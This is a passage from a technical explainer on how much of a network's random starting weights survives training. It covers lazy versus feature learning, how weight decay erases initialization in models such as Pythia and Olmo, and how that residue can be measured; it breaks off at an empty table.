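The lazy networks did worse than an earlier method that trains only a linear model on fixed random features, which had reached 84.2%. Part of the gap comes from the lazy networks' failure to fit their training data, which Chizat and colleagues trace to a badly conditioned linear problem. They also cite a specially designed linearized network that reached 77.4%. They conclude that well-performing networks are far from the lazy limit.

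A network may also change regime partway through training. In grokking, a network's accuracy on new data jumps long after it has fit the training data. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) describes an interpretation by Kumar and colleagues in which the network starts lazy and later learns features. If so, a kernel test on an early checkpoint would give the wrong regime for the finished model.

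### Why small movement does not mean lazy training

The weights of a lazy network barely move, but small weight movement doesn't prove that a network is lazy. Yang and colleagues show why by comparing the spectral norm with the Frobenius norm. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, or equivalently of the squared singular values, so it counts every direction, not only the strongest.

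They define feature learning by what happens to the activations. A typical hidden activation should be around 1 in size, and training should change it by an amount that is also around 1, however wide the network is. For square matrices, this works if the starting weights and the update both have a spectral norm around 1. (For other shapes, it is the square root of outputs over inputs.)

The spectral norm is the right measure because updates align with the activations that produced them. When the layer again receives the activation vector $h$ that produced a rank-one update, the update scales the length of $h$ by the update's spectral norm. The random starting matrix scales it by a fixed fraction of its own spectral norm, about half for a square Gaussian matrix. If the two norms are similar, the update and the starting weights contribute similar amounts to the output.

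An $n\times n$ random matrix with spectral norm 1 has about $n$ singular values of order 1, so its Frobenius norm is around $\sqrt n$. A rank-one update with the same spectral norm has a Frobenius norm of only 1.

The spectral condition is equivalent to the maximal update parametrization, or μP, a set of rules for scaling each layer's initialization and learning rate with width. The scaling that Jacot and colleagues use starts the output layer $\sqrt n$ times larger than μP does and takes smaller steps. Yang and colleagues point out that rescaling the network's output and lowering the learning rate to match turns this scaling into μP, which is the same adjustment as lowering $\alpha$.

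They tested both recipes on three-layer networks between 16 and 4,096 neurons wide, trained for 10,000 steps on 200 photographs of airplanes and cars. With μP, the relative change in the hidden activations stayed about the same at every width, and so did that of the middle weight matrix, measured in spectral norm. With the tangent-kernel scaling, both fell as $1/\sqrt n$. The Frobenius norm was misleading because its relative change could shrink with width even under μP. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) measured this shrinkage across all the weights of a network, and its results supply the last row of the following table, which ignores constant factors.

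| Relative change during training | Lazy | Feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden activations | $1/\sqrt n$ | constant |
| Weights, spectral norm | $1/\sqrt n$ | constant |
| Weights, Frobenius norm | $1/n$ | $1/\sqrt n$ |

At a width of 4,096, the last row is about 0.02% for lazy training and 1.6% for feature learning. Both values are so small that someone who looked only at that row might conclude that neither network's weights had moved.

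### A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix

Take a matrix of this size whose starting entries are independent Gaussian numbers with variance $1/4{,}096$, so a typical entry has size $1/64$. Its Frobenius norm is

$$\sqrt{4{,}096^2 \times \tfrac{1}{4{,}096}} = 64.$$

The spectral norm of a Gaussian matrix is close to the standard deviation of its entries times the sum of the square roots of its two dimensions. Here that product is $\tfrac{1}{64}(64+64) = 2$.

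An update $2uv^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ are unit vectors, has spectral norm 2, the same as the starting matrix. Its Frobenius norm is also 2, so its squared Frobenius norm is $4/4{,}096$, or about 0.1%, of the starting matrix's.

If the layer receives the vector $v$, the starting matrix produces a random vector of length about 1, and the update adds a vector of length 2 in the direction $u$. The two are nearly perpendicular, so the output has length about 2.24, and the update accounts for four fifths of its squared length. The update barely changes the output for a random input of length 1. Such an input typically overlaps with $v$ by only about $1/64$, so the update adds a vector of length about 0.03 to an output of length about 1.

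In a lazy network of this width, we would expect an update with a spectral norm of about $2/64 \approx 0.03$. It would change the response to $v$ by about 3% and make up roughly 0.00002% of the squared norm. Initialization residue therefore accounts for about 99.9% of the squared norm in the feature-learning network and more than 99.9999% in the lazy one. These shares are nearly the same, although only the feature-learning network has learned to respond strongly to $v$.

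The update's entries are so small that adding it would flip the signs of only about 1% of the weights. This fits Sakai and Ichikawa's finding that most weights keep their initial sign. It also means that a preserved sign pattern is not evidence of lazy training either.

Stable rank, the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, changes much more. According to random-matrix theory, the update raises the largest singular value from 2 to about 2.5, which lowers the stable rank from $4{,}096/4 = 1{,}024$ to about 656. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) uses stable rank and the cosine similarity between rows to compare language models that started from weights of different sizes.

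Without weight decay, we should expect most of the squared norm of a wide hidden matrix to be residue from initialization in both lazy and feature-learning training, as long as training writes to relatively few directions with strengths not much larger than those already in the matrix. For the learned part to match the random part in squared norm, training would have to write 1,024 directions of strength 2, or about 41 of strength 10. A small training set is unlikely to do that, but a long pretraining run on varied text might. The share of residue in a language model therefore has to be measured, and weight decay can make it far smaller than the width argument predicts.

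### Measured distances

Small networks behave much as this calculation suggests. In *Effect of the initial configuration of weights on the training and function*, Jesus, Antunes and colleagues (2020) trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 10 to 1,000 neurons each on images of digits, clothing and handwritten symbols. They used plain stochastic gradient descent and mention no weight decay. To make the starting weights visible, they set some of the weights between the hidden layers to zero so that the remaining random weights formed the letter "a".

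With 512 neurons per layer, the letter was still clearly visible after 1,000 passes through the data and did not affect how well the network trained. In a plot of final weights against starting weights for wide networks, the peak of the distribution followed a line with slope very close to 1. With 256 neurons per layer, the letter faded and then disappeared when the loss suddenly blew up late in training. The threshold for this instability was about 300 neurons per layer.

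Jesus and colleagues suggest that gradient descent can only find good solutions near its random starting point. Their results are compatible with this but could also occur if it were false. Their initialization gives a 512 by 512 matrix a spectral norm of about 2 and a Frobenius norm of about 23. Training would have to add about 128 directions of strength 2 before the learned part matched the random part in Frobenius norm. The network could therefore have learned dozens of strong new features while the letter marked in the initial weights stayed readable. The smallest networks in their experiments also moved the farthest and learned the least, so distance was not a measure of learning.

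Distance is more informative when we compare networks of the same architecture and width. *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024) trained convolutional networks while varying $\gamma$, which divides the output and so acts as the inverse of $\alpha$. After enough training, the distance from the starting weights grew as $\gamma^{1/L}$, where $L$ is the depth. This held for the Frobenius norm, the spectral norm and the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values). In a five-layer network, making $\gamma$ 1,000 times larger would move the weights only about four times as far.

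Comparable distances for language models are scarce, but in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether shared starting weights still matter after pretraining. They gave a "teacher" model a preference for some animal, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on them. Students often picked up the preference even though the numbers never mention animals. They used small Pythia language models, some of which share their starting weights and some the order of their training data.

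Among Pythia models, when teacher and student had the same starting weights but different data orders, 47% of the students preferred the animal more than every control student did. When they had the same data order but different starting weights, 16% did. This suggests that the starting weights still affected how well the models transmitted preferences to each other after pretraining. In OLMo, another model family, the order was reversed, with 37% of students passing the same threshold when they shared starting weights but not the training corpus, and 48% when they shared the corpus but not the starting weights. These results don't show how far the weights moved or whether training was lazy or feature-learning, because two models that start from the same weights could develop similar features in the same places while moving far from where they began.

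### The regime of language models

Researchers generally think that large language models learn features, although much of the evidence is indirect. Yang and colleagues describe a recent consensus, reached after debate over which regime performs better, that feature learning usually helps in practice at large scale. The theory of lazy training also fits language models poorly. According to *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026), theoretical studies of training typically assume far more parameters than training samples, whereas language models usually train on many more tokens than they have parameters.

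Lazy training remains common in theoretical work partly because it is easier to analyze, so its use there is not evidence that real models are lazy. *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (2025) derives its bounds for transformers whose weights stay within a small ball around their starting values. According to the paper, a transformer that learns features could improve faster than its formula predicts, because the kernel could adapt to the task. Extending the analysis to this case would require an equation for how the kernel changes during training.

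Checkpoints of real models offer more direct evidence. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) follows concepts in the hidden layers of several language models over eight checkpoints. In every Pythia model it examined, its measures rose with training at all six sampled layers, not just the last few. We would expect this from feature learning, but small changes to many activations can also have a large combined effect in a lazy network, so the kernel test above would be more conclusive.

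Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a feature. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that features can be meaningfully defined for lazy networks, as quantities that capture statistical correlations between data points, and that these features evolve during training. Under that definition, lazy networks can learn features even though their weights stay close to $W_0$. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) argues that the category of feature learning is too broad, because it can include networks with different architectures, objectives and initializations that learn in different ways. It proposes studying the geometry of the representations instead of the weights or the tangent kernel.

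## How much of the starting weights weight decay erases

A wide network trained without weight decay can keep nearly all of its random starting weights. Weight decay shrinks them at every step, and for any component that the loss never changes, how much is left at the end depends only on the training recipe.

### The survival factor

AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, updates a weight matrix by

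$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta_t u_t - \eta_t\,\delta\, W_t,$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$, $u_t$ is Adam's rescaled average gradient and $\delta$ is the decay coefficient. This form of decay is called decoupled, because the shrinking term does not go through Adam's rescaling. If a weight never receives a gradient, its entry in $u_t$ is zero and each step multiplies it by $1-\eta_t\delta$. After $T$ steps,

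$$W_T = W_0\prod_{t}(1-\eta_t\delta) \approx W_0\,\exp\Bigl(-\delta\sum_t\eta_t\Bigr).$$

Weight decay multiplies the starting weights by a survival factor, $\prod_t(1-\eta_t\delta)\approx\exp(-\delta\sum_t\eta_t)$, where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$, $\delta$ is the weight decay coefficient, and $\delta\sum_t\eta_t$ is the accumulated decay. The approximation is very close because $\eta_t\delta$ is usually below $10^{-4}$. Only the sum of the learning rates matters, so a schedule that starts high erases as much as one that ends high if their sums are equal.

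| Decay | Mean learning rate | Steps | Accumulated decay | Survival factor | Share of squared norm left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00015 | 100,000 | 1.5 | 22% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 0.00015 | 100,000 | 0.15 | 86% | 74% |
| 0.1 | 0.00015 | 1,000,000 | 15 | $3\times10^{-7}$ | $9\times10^{-14}$ |

Weight decay multiplies every weight by the same factor, so it doesn't change the signs of the weights or the ratios between their singular values. A frozen component that has shrunk to 22% of its original size has the same random structure it had at initialization.

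With plain gradient descent, momentum or Muon, the formula applies to the whole frozen component. With AdamW it applies strictly only to individual weights with no gradient, because Adam's rescaling can push updates into directions outside the input span. For the rest of the matrix, we can unroll the update to see what the factor means:

$$W_T = W_0\prod_t(1-\eta_t\delta)\;-\;\sum_s \eta_s u_s\prod_{t>s}(1-\eta_t\delta).$$

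The first term is the part of $W_0$ that remains after decay. The updates in the second term may also cancel some of $W_0$ along well-trained directions, so the survival factor is best read as an estimate of how much of $W_0$ remains along directions where training did little.

*How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (Wang and Aitchison, 2024) describes the same sum as a moving average of past updates. Its time scale is about $1/(\eta\delta)$ steps, or 67,000 steps for a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.00015 and a decay $\delta$ of 0.1. Decay shrinks the first few updates by almost the same factor as $W_0$, so it erases early learning about as fast as it erases the random start, unless later gradients renew what the network learned.

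When the learning rate changes during training, the time scale of weight decay changes too. *Straight to Zero* (2025) points out that how much earlier updates contribute to the weights depends on the whole schedule, not just the current value of $\eta_t\delta$. The contribution of the starting values also depends on the whole schedule.

### Predictions for Pythia and Olmo

Pythia is a set of language models from the research group EleutherAI, with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained every size for 143,000 steps. The learning rate rises to its peak over the first 1% of training, then falls along a cosine curve to 10% of the peak. It therefore averages about 55% of the peak and, summed over all steps, comes to about 78,600 times the peak. The model card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* lists the peaks, which fall from 0.001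 for the smallest model to 0.00012 for the two largest.

Published accounts disagree on the decay coefficient. *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (2026) gives 0.01 for Pythia-70M, while *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) gives 0.1 for the suite. The configuration that Biderman and colleagues published has a value below 0.1, which favors 0.01. The disagreement matters a great deal for the prediction:

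| Pythia model | Peak learning rate | Survival with decay 0.01 | Survival with decay 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.001 | 46% | 0.04% |
| 160M | 0.0006 | 62% | 0.9% |
| 410M and 1B | 0.0003 | 79% | 9% |
| 1.4B | 0.0002 | 85% | 21% |
| 2.8B | 0.00016 | 88% | 28% |
| 6.9B and 12B | 0.00012 | 91% | 39% |

The larger models keep more of their starting weights because they trained at lower learning rates for the same number of steps. If the weight decay coefficient was 0.01, someone who develops a method on Pythia-70M and applies it to Pythia-12B would find about twice as much leftover randomness in the weights that gradients never changed. Biderman and colleagues saved the weights at step 0, so anyone can compare these predictions with the starting values.

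*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in batches of about 4.2 million, or about 1.41 million steps. Its learning rate peaked at 0.0003 and fell to a tenth of that along a cosine curve with a stretched second half. The 32-billion-parameter model used larger batches, a peak of 0.0006 and about 656,000 steps. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) gives the settings for OLMo-1B, an earlier and smaller model from the institute, as a weight decay of 0.1 and a cosine schedule from 0.0004 to 0.00004 over 2 trillion tokens. The paper's own experiments cut that schedule off at 200 billion tokens.

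The predictions below use a decay of 0.1 throughout. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) calls this the standard default.

| Run | Steps | Accumulated decay | Survival factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B recipe, stopped at 200 billion tokens | 47,700 | 1.9 | 15% |
| OLMo-1B recipe, all 2 trillion tokens | 477,000 | 10.5 | 0.003% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 1,414,000 | 21.4 | $5\times10^{-10}$ |
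| Olmo 3 32B | 656,000 | 23 | $1\times10^{-10}$ |

Two further training stages would nearly halve the fraction of Olmo 3 7B's starting weights that survives. With a weight decay coefficient of 0.01, the same model would keep 12%, so the coefficient is worth confirming in the training code before relying on the prediction. Using the learning rate from the end of the run for every step would give a survival factor of 1.4%, which is tens of millions of times too high.

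If these recipes are right, a weight in Pythia-12B that never received a gradient still has 91% of its starting value, while the same kind of weight in Olmo 3 7B has decayed to effectively zero. The Olmo run had about ten times as many steps, ten times the weight decay and a higher learning rate.

Fine-tuning does not necessarily erase what remains of the starting weights. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* used a decay of $10^{-7}$ to fine-tune its models, which would leave the 15% in the first row of the table almost unchanged.

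Some parameters are exempt from weight decay. *Measuring Structured Predictability* reports that Pythia's normalization parameters and biases are exempt, but this leaves little randomness because such parameters usually start at exactly 1 or 0. Olmo 3's embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, are also exempt, and they start at random values. An embedding that never receives a gradient keeps its exact initial value, even after 1.4 million steps of decay have erased the weights in the layers above that receive no gradient.

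*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* trained versions of OLMo-2-1B, a model from the previous generation, with decay coefficients of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0. At fixed learning rates, tripling the coefficient cubes the survival factor. A component that keeps 15% of its starting value at a decay of 0.1 would keep all of it at 0, 0.3% at 0.3, and a fraction of about $6\times10^{-9}$ at 1.0. Because the training recipes differ only in decay, comparing these models could show how much of a method's result comes from leftover initialization.

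### What takes the place of the starting values

The weights do not vanish as decay erases the random start, because the updates keep adding to them. Suppose that a weight's gradient is pure noise, so that each AdamW step moves it by $\eta$ in a random direction. Each step then adds $\eta^2$ to its expected square, while decay removes about $2\eta\delta$ of that square. The two balance at

$$w^2 = \frac{\eta}{2\delta}.$$

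*Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution* also derives a target weight scale proportional to $\sqrt{\eta/\delta}$. On Pythia-70M, the scale rose at first. The paper attributes 88–94% of the rise to updates pointing along the existing weights, which it treats as the learning signal, and little to noise. The scale then overshot the target, which was falling along with the learning rate, and weight decay gradually brought the scale down.

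With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, weights that receive only noisy updates settle at a typical size of about 0.039, where decay balances the noise. A 4,096-wide matrix like the one in the previous section starts with a typical entry of $1/64$, or 0.016. Independent random updates would move a weight by that much in about 2,700 steps, while decay needs about 33,000 steps to reduce the starting value to 37%. A weight with a small, noisy gradient may therefore hold mostly optimizer noise long before decay has removed its initial value. The size of the weights and their random appearance don't show whether they hold leftover initialization or optimizer noise.

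### L2 penalties inside Adam

An older way to implement decay adds a penalty of $\tfrac{\delta}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2$ to the loss. The penalty's gradient is $\delta W$, so a step of plain gradient descent shrinks the weights by $\eta\delta W$, as decoupled decay does. The two methods are very different under Adam. *Continuous-Time Analysis of Adaptive Optimization and Normalization* (2024) explains that the penalty adds a multiple of the weights to the gradient before Adam processes it, while AdamW subtracts the decay term from the weights separately.

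If a weight has no loss gradient, its entire gradient under coupled decay is $\delta w$. Adam divides the average gradient by its typical size, about $\delta|w|$, so the coefficient $\delta$ cancels and the first step has size $\eta$ however weak the penalty is. With a learning rate of 0.00015, a weight of 0.016 would shrink to under 1% of its starting value within a few hundred steps. Decoupled decay with a coefficient of 0.1 would still leave 22% after 100,000 steps.

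When an L2 penalty is applied inside Adam, a weight whose gradients have typical size $r$ has an effective decay coefficient of $\delta/r$. A weight with gradients around 0.0001 therefore decays 100 times as fast as one with gradients around 0.01. The penalty acts most strongly on weights that training barely uses, including most of those where we would expect leftover initialization.

The optimizer's name does not always show which version of weight decay a model used, because many programs offer decoupled decay under the name Adam. Pythia's published configuration lists Adam, but *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution* models the run with the AdamW update, and the predictions above use the same update. If the training code had instead added the penalty to the gradient, weights with no loss gradient would be near zero in every Pythia model.

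### Layers followed by normalization

Many networks normalize a layer's output by dividing it by its typical size. Multiplying the layer's weight matrix by any positive constant then doesn't change what the rest of the network receives. Olmo 3 normalizes the output of each attention and feed-forward block, as well as the queries and keys that decide which tokens an attention head reads from. If the gradients stopped and only decay continued, the learned and random parts of such a weight matrix would shrink together, and normalization would cancel the shrinkage, leaving the network's function unchanged.

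Decay instead determines how fast training can turn the matrix towards new directions. Rescaling $W$ does not change the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to $W$, and each gradient step makes $W$ slightly longer. Under plain gradient descent with a gradient $u$, a step adds $\eta^2\lVert u\rVert^2$ to the squared length and decay removes about $2\eta\delta\lVert W\rVert^2$. When these are equal, each step rotates the matrix by an angle of

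$$\frac{\eta\lVert u\rVert}{\lVert W\rVert} = \sqrt{2\eta\delta}$$

radians. If successive rotations are independent, each multiplies the expected cosine similarity with the original direction by $\cos\sqrt{2\eta\delta}$, or about $1-\eta\delta$. This is the same factor by which decay shrinks a frozen weight, so the turnover time of the matrix is again $1/(\eta\delta)$ steps. Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), who studied normalized networks, call the product $\eta\delta$ the intrinsic learning rate.

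With a learning rate of 0.00015 and a decay of 0.1, each step turns the matrix by about 0.3 degrees, and the turnover time is 67,000 steps. The formula applies to a matrix whose length has settled and whose gradients act in all directions. A frozen component does not turn. Its share of the matrix falls because the updates replenish the other components but not this one, and the layer's output depends on that share.

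### Quantities that gradient descent conserves

Residue can also persist in weights that receive gradients on every step. The simplest case is a model with two weights in a row, $f(x) = abx$, trained on the squared error $(abx-y)^2$. If we write $e = 2(abx-y)x$, the gradients are $eb$ for $a$ and $ea$ for $b$. In the limit of very small steps, called gradient flow,

$$\frac{d}{dt}(a^2-b^2) = 2a(-eb) - 2b(-ea) = 0.$$

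The imbalance $a^2-b^2$ therefore keeps its starting value throughout training, although both weights change. With $x=1$ and $y=3$, gradient flow from $(2, 0.5)$ ends at about $(2.33, 1.29)$, and from $(0.5, 0.5)$ it ends at about $(1.73, 1.73)$. Both products are 3, so the two models compute the same function, but their weights differ because they started at different points. The two solutions are related by one of the free rescalings in the section on degenerate parameters, and the starting weights determine which of the equivalent settings training reaches.

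Weight decay adds $-\delta a$ and $-\delta b$ to the two equations, and the imbalance then follows

$$\frac{d}{dt}(a^2-b^2) = -2\delta\,(a^2-b^2).$$

The imbalance decays as $e^{-2\delta t}$, where $t$ is the sum of the learning rates, so it is multiplied by the square of the survival factor $e^{-\delta t}$. With an accumulated decay of $\delta t = 1.5$, the first model's imbalance would fall from 3.75 to about 0.19, even though both weights receive gradients throughout.

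*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin et al., 2020) derives such laws from symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the loss the same. Gradient flow conserves the difference between the squared lengths of a ReLU neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, because the neuron has the same symmetry as the two-weight model. It conserves the squared length of the weights in a layer followed by normalization. In a classifier that ends in a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, it conserves the sum of the output weights over all classes, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Weight decay makes each of these quantities shrink exponentially. The paper also works out how finite learning rates disturb them.

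Even without weight decay, finite gradient descent steps change the imbalance in the two-weight model. Each step multiplies it by $1-\eta^2e^2$, so the change is second-order in the learning rate and stops when the error reaches zero. With random batches the error keeps fluctuating, so the imbalance continues to shrink slowly.

Adam breaks the conservation law much faster, but it does not necessarily erase the starting values. In an idealized version where every step has size $\eta$, both weights move by the same amount, so training from $(2, 0.5)$ ends near $(2.64, 1.14)$. The imbalance grows from 3.75 to 5.66, but the difference $a-b$ stays at 1.5, so the final weights still depend on the starting point.

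### ResNets started at different scales

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive test of whether such effects change a network's predictions, in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*. They trained ResNets, a common type of image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 photographs and varied the size of the random starting weights. The standard deviation of each starting weight was $\sigma_w$ divided by the square root of the layer's number of inputs, with 25 values of $\sigma_w$ from 0.1 to 2.5. In the main experiment, they trained a nine-layer network with batch normalization for every combination of $\sigma_w$, five optimizers and five batch sizes, using 10 random seeds each, for a total of 6,250 networks.

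All of them started with a learning rate of 0.001 and trained for 300 passes through the data. From each run, Das and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out validation images. They averaged the test accuracy over the seeds at each scale and measured "initialization memory" as the difference between the highest and lowest averages.

With plain stochastic gradient descent and batches of 128, accuracy on new images fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, even though training accuracy exceeded 99.5% at every scale.

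| Optimizer | Weight decay | Spread, batches of 128 | Spread, batches of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | none | 26.5 points | 22.8 points |
| Adam | none | 4.3 points | 1.6 points |
| AdamW | 0.0001 | 4.7 points | |
| Muon | 0.0001 | 4.0 points | |

Momentum reduced the spread to 10.9 points with batches of 16 but barely reduced it with batches of 128. Under plain gradient descent, the length of the final weights followed the length of the starting weights, while under Adam, AdamW and Muon it converged to a common range.

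Weight decay cannot explain the good results of AdamW and Muon, because Adam did equally well without it. With batches of 128, the learning rates sum to about 47, so a decay of 0.0001 adds up to 0.005. By the survival formula, that would leave 99.5% of an otherwise untouched weight in place, yet the networks' accuracy had stopped depending on the starting scale.

Das and colleagues then looked for ways to make plain gradient descent less dependent on the scale. Training for 5,000 passes instead of 300 left the spread at about 26 points, although this control used only one seed and five scales. Raising the learning rate worked better with small batches than with large ones. With batches of 16, a learning rate of 0.01 cut the spread to 9.7 points and one of 0.1 cut it to 4.5, compared with 23.8 and 8.1 points for batches of 128. Combining a learning rate of 0.01 with an L2 penalty of 0.01 worked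 best, cutting the spread to 0.3 points at both batch sizes.

With batches of 128, a standard recipe for this kind of network (a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, a decay of 0.0005 and randomly altered training images) gave 94.2% accuracy at both extreme scales, the highest in the study. The spread fell slightly in deeper networks, to 20.4 points for a ResNet with 110 layers, but at large scales these networks increasingly failed to fit even their training data.

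To explain the pattern, Das and colleagues propose that the relevant measure of time is accumulated regularization, not the number of passes through the data. They define a separate clock for each mechanism, where $b$ is the batch size:

| Mechanism | Clock |
|---|---|
| Noise from finite steps on random batches | $\frac1b\sum_t\eta_t^2$ |
| L2 penalty or weight decay | $\delta\sum_t\eta_t$ |
| Adaptive rescaling | $\sum_t\eta_t$ |

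The decay clock is the accumulated decay from the survival formula. The noise clock depends on the learning rate to second order, as in the two-weight model, and larger batches slow it down because they average out more noise.

By their estimates, which treat the learning rate as constant, the noise clock reached only 0.0007 after 300 passes with batches of 128 and 0.012 after 5,000. These low values fit the failure of longer training to reduce the spread. With batches of 16 and a learning rate of 0.01, the clock reached 4.7 and the spread dropped sharply. With the L2 penalty, the spread was still 17.4 points at a clock value of 0.94 but below 1 point at 4.7. The threshold therefore lies between about 1 and 5, though accounting for the cosine schedule would roughly halve these figures. In the survival formula, an accumulated decay of 1 leaves 37% of the starting value, and a decay of 5 leaves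 0.7%.

When Das and colleagues plotted the sensitivity to scale against these clocks, the curves for the five batch sizes approximately coincided. They describe the clocks as organizing principles derived from simpler models, not as a theorem about ResNets. No single threshold applies to all three clocks, because their units differ.

Some of the dependence on scale probably comes from normalization. Plain gradient descent rotates a normalized layer's weights at a speed proportional to $1/\lVert W\rVert^2$, so starting weights that are 25 times larger make the first rotations 625 times slower. Adam's steps don't depend on the gradient's size, so the same change makes the first rotations only 25 times slower. A network with large starting weights could therefore do badly because its layers learned too slowly, even if the particular random values did no harm.

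The experiment measures how much test accuracy depends on the scale of the starting weights, not whether individual weights kept their starting values. Averaging over seeds removes any effect of the particular random draw, and a network could reach the same accuracy from every scale while much of $W_0$ remained in its matrices. Das and colleagues didn't test language models, and they list language-model pretraining among the settings to test next.

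### Decay also erases what the network learned

If decay could remove residue without touching anything useful, the simplest remedy would be to train with more of it. But decay acts on every weight, and learned weights survive only if gradients keep renewing them. For a squared loss and gradient descent, a weight on a direction with average squared activation $\lambda$ settles at a share

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\delta}$$

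of the value that it would have without decay. With a decay of 0.01, the weight on a direction of average size 1 keeps 99% of that value. If the direction is active at size 1 on only one input in 100, the weight keeps 50%, and on one input in 10,000 it keeps 1%. Adam counters some of this by taking larger steps on weights with small gradients.

AdamW still shrinks learned weights when the training data doesn't use them. At a learning rate of 0.00015 and a weight decay of 0.1, a weight halves about every 46,000 steps. If the network learned something by step 10,000 and no later data used it, 26% of that weight would remain at step 100,000, compared with 22% of a random starting value. Decay would therefore do little to separate what the network learned early from leftover initialization in the final matrix.

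Research on grokking provides a clear example of weight decay deleting learned structure. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the possible sums and a decay coefficient of 1. They worked out the algorithm the network eventually used, which represents the numbers as waves of a few frequencies. This let them remove either those frequencies or everything else and measure how much the network's performance depended on each.

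The network memorized its training examples in about 1,400 steps. It built the wave-based algorithm over the next 8,000 steps, while its accuracy on new sums stayed low. In the final phase, which Nanda and colleagues call cleanup, weight decay removed the memorizing components, and accuracy on new sums jumped.

Weight decay had already erased most of the random initialization before cleanup began. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 1, about 25% of the starting weights survive after 1,400 steps and 0.008% after 9,400, when cleanup began. During cleanup, decay removed a solution that the network had learned. It could do so because another algorithm in the network already fit the training data with smaller weights.

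Later work on grokking supports this account of decay. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) argues that decay favors whichever solution produces the same outputs with smaller weights, and that memorizing takes smaller weights when there are fewer examples. Varma and colleagues predicted that a grokked network would lose its general solution if training continued on a much smaller dataset, and they observed this loss, which they call ungrokking. But Kumar and colleagues obtained grokking in a small network without weight decay, so a late jump in accuracy does not prove that decay has cleaned up the weights.

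Language models train with far less weight decay than these small networks, and the best amount is still uncertain. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* found that the coefficient with the lowest pretraining loss can be the default of 0.1 or higher, depending on the training regime. If developers raise the coefficient, future models will retain less of their random initialization and less of what their training data mentioned early and rarely again.

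## Measuring what remains when the starting weights are known

The survival formula predicts how much of a weight's starting value remains if gradients never change it. If we have a copy of $W_0$, we can directly measure its overlap with the trained weights. Some developers publish the weights from step 0, as Pythia's did. Others publish the training code and random seed, which let us regenerate $W_0$ if we use the same software version, the same order of random draws and sometimes the same kind of hardware. A correct reconstruction should almost match the earliest saved checkpoint.

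### Three measures and a control

Treat each matrix as one long list of numbers, and write $\langle W, W_0\rangle$ for the sum of the products of matching entries. The projection coefficient is the multiple of $W_0$ that comes closest to $W$:

$$c = \frac{\langle W, W_0\rangle}{\lVert W_0\rVert_F^2}.$$

The cosine is $\langle W, W_0\rangle$ divided by the Frobenius norms of both matrices. Its square is the share of $W$'s squared norm that $cW_0$ accounts for. The third measure is the share of entries whose sign is the same in $W$ and $W_0$. If the entries of both matrices are roughly Gaussian and their cosine is $\rho$, that share is

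$$1 - \frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi}.$$

The measures respond differently to the same history, as these idealized cases show:

| What happened after the random draw | Coefficient | Cosine | Signs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decay shrank every weight to 22% | 0.22 | 1.00 | 100% |
| The same decay, plus independent noise as large as the starting weights | 0.22 | 0.21 | 57% |
| Training erased half of the input directions and left the rest alone | 0.50 | 0.71 | 75% |
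| Training added one direction of strength 2 to the 4,096-wide matrix | 1.00 | 0.9995 | 99% |
| Comparison with a different seed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 50% |

The coefficient detects a shrunken copy of $W_0$ even under a lot of noise, but it doesn't distinguish weak residue everywhere from strong residue in a few directions. Uniform shrinkage doesn't change the cosine, but adding anything else to the matrix lowers it. The sign share doesn't depend on magnitudes. None of the three detects the strong feature in the fourth row, so the largest singular values of $W - cW_0$ are also worth computing.

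To separate weak residue from partial erasure, we can compute the coefficient for one input direction $v$ at a time:

$$c(v) = \frac{(Wv)\cdot(W_0v)}{\lVert W_0v\rVert^2}.$$

For a frozen direction, $c(v)$ should equal the survival factor, and $Wv$ should point exactly along $W_0v$. For a well-trained direction, $c(v)$ should be near zero. Plotting $c(v)$ against the average squared activation along each direction would show where training stopped overwriting the random initialization.

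The control repeats every calculation with starting weights from a different seed. For a matrix with $N$ entries, the cosine with an unrelated random matrix varies around zero by about $1/\sqrt N$, or 0.00024 for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. A measured cosine of 0.01 would therefore be clear evidence of residue, although the residue would account for only 0.01% of the squared norm. The control also detects overlap that doesn't come from the random draw. For example, normalization parameters that start at exactly 1 have a high cosine with their starting values whichever seed is used.

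### Surviving signs with learned magnitudes

Eight weights are enough to show how these numbers can mislead. The last row contains starting weights from another seed.

| Weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
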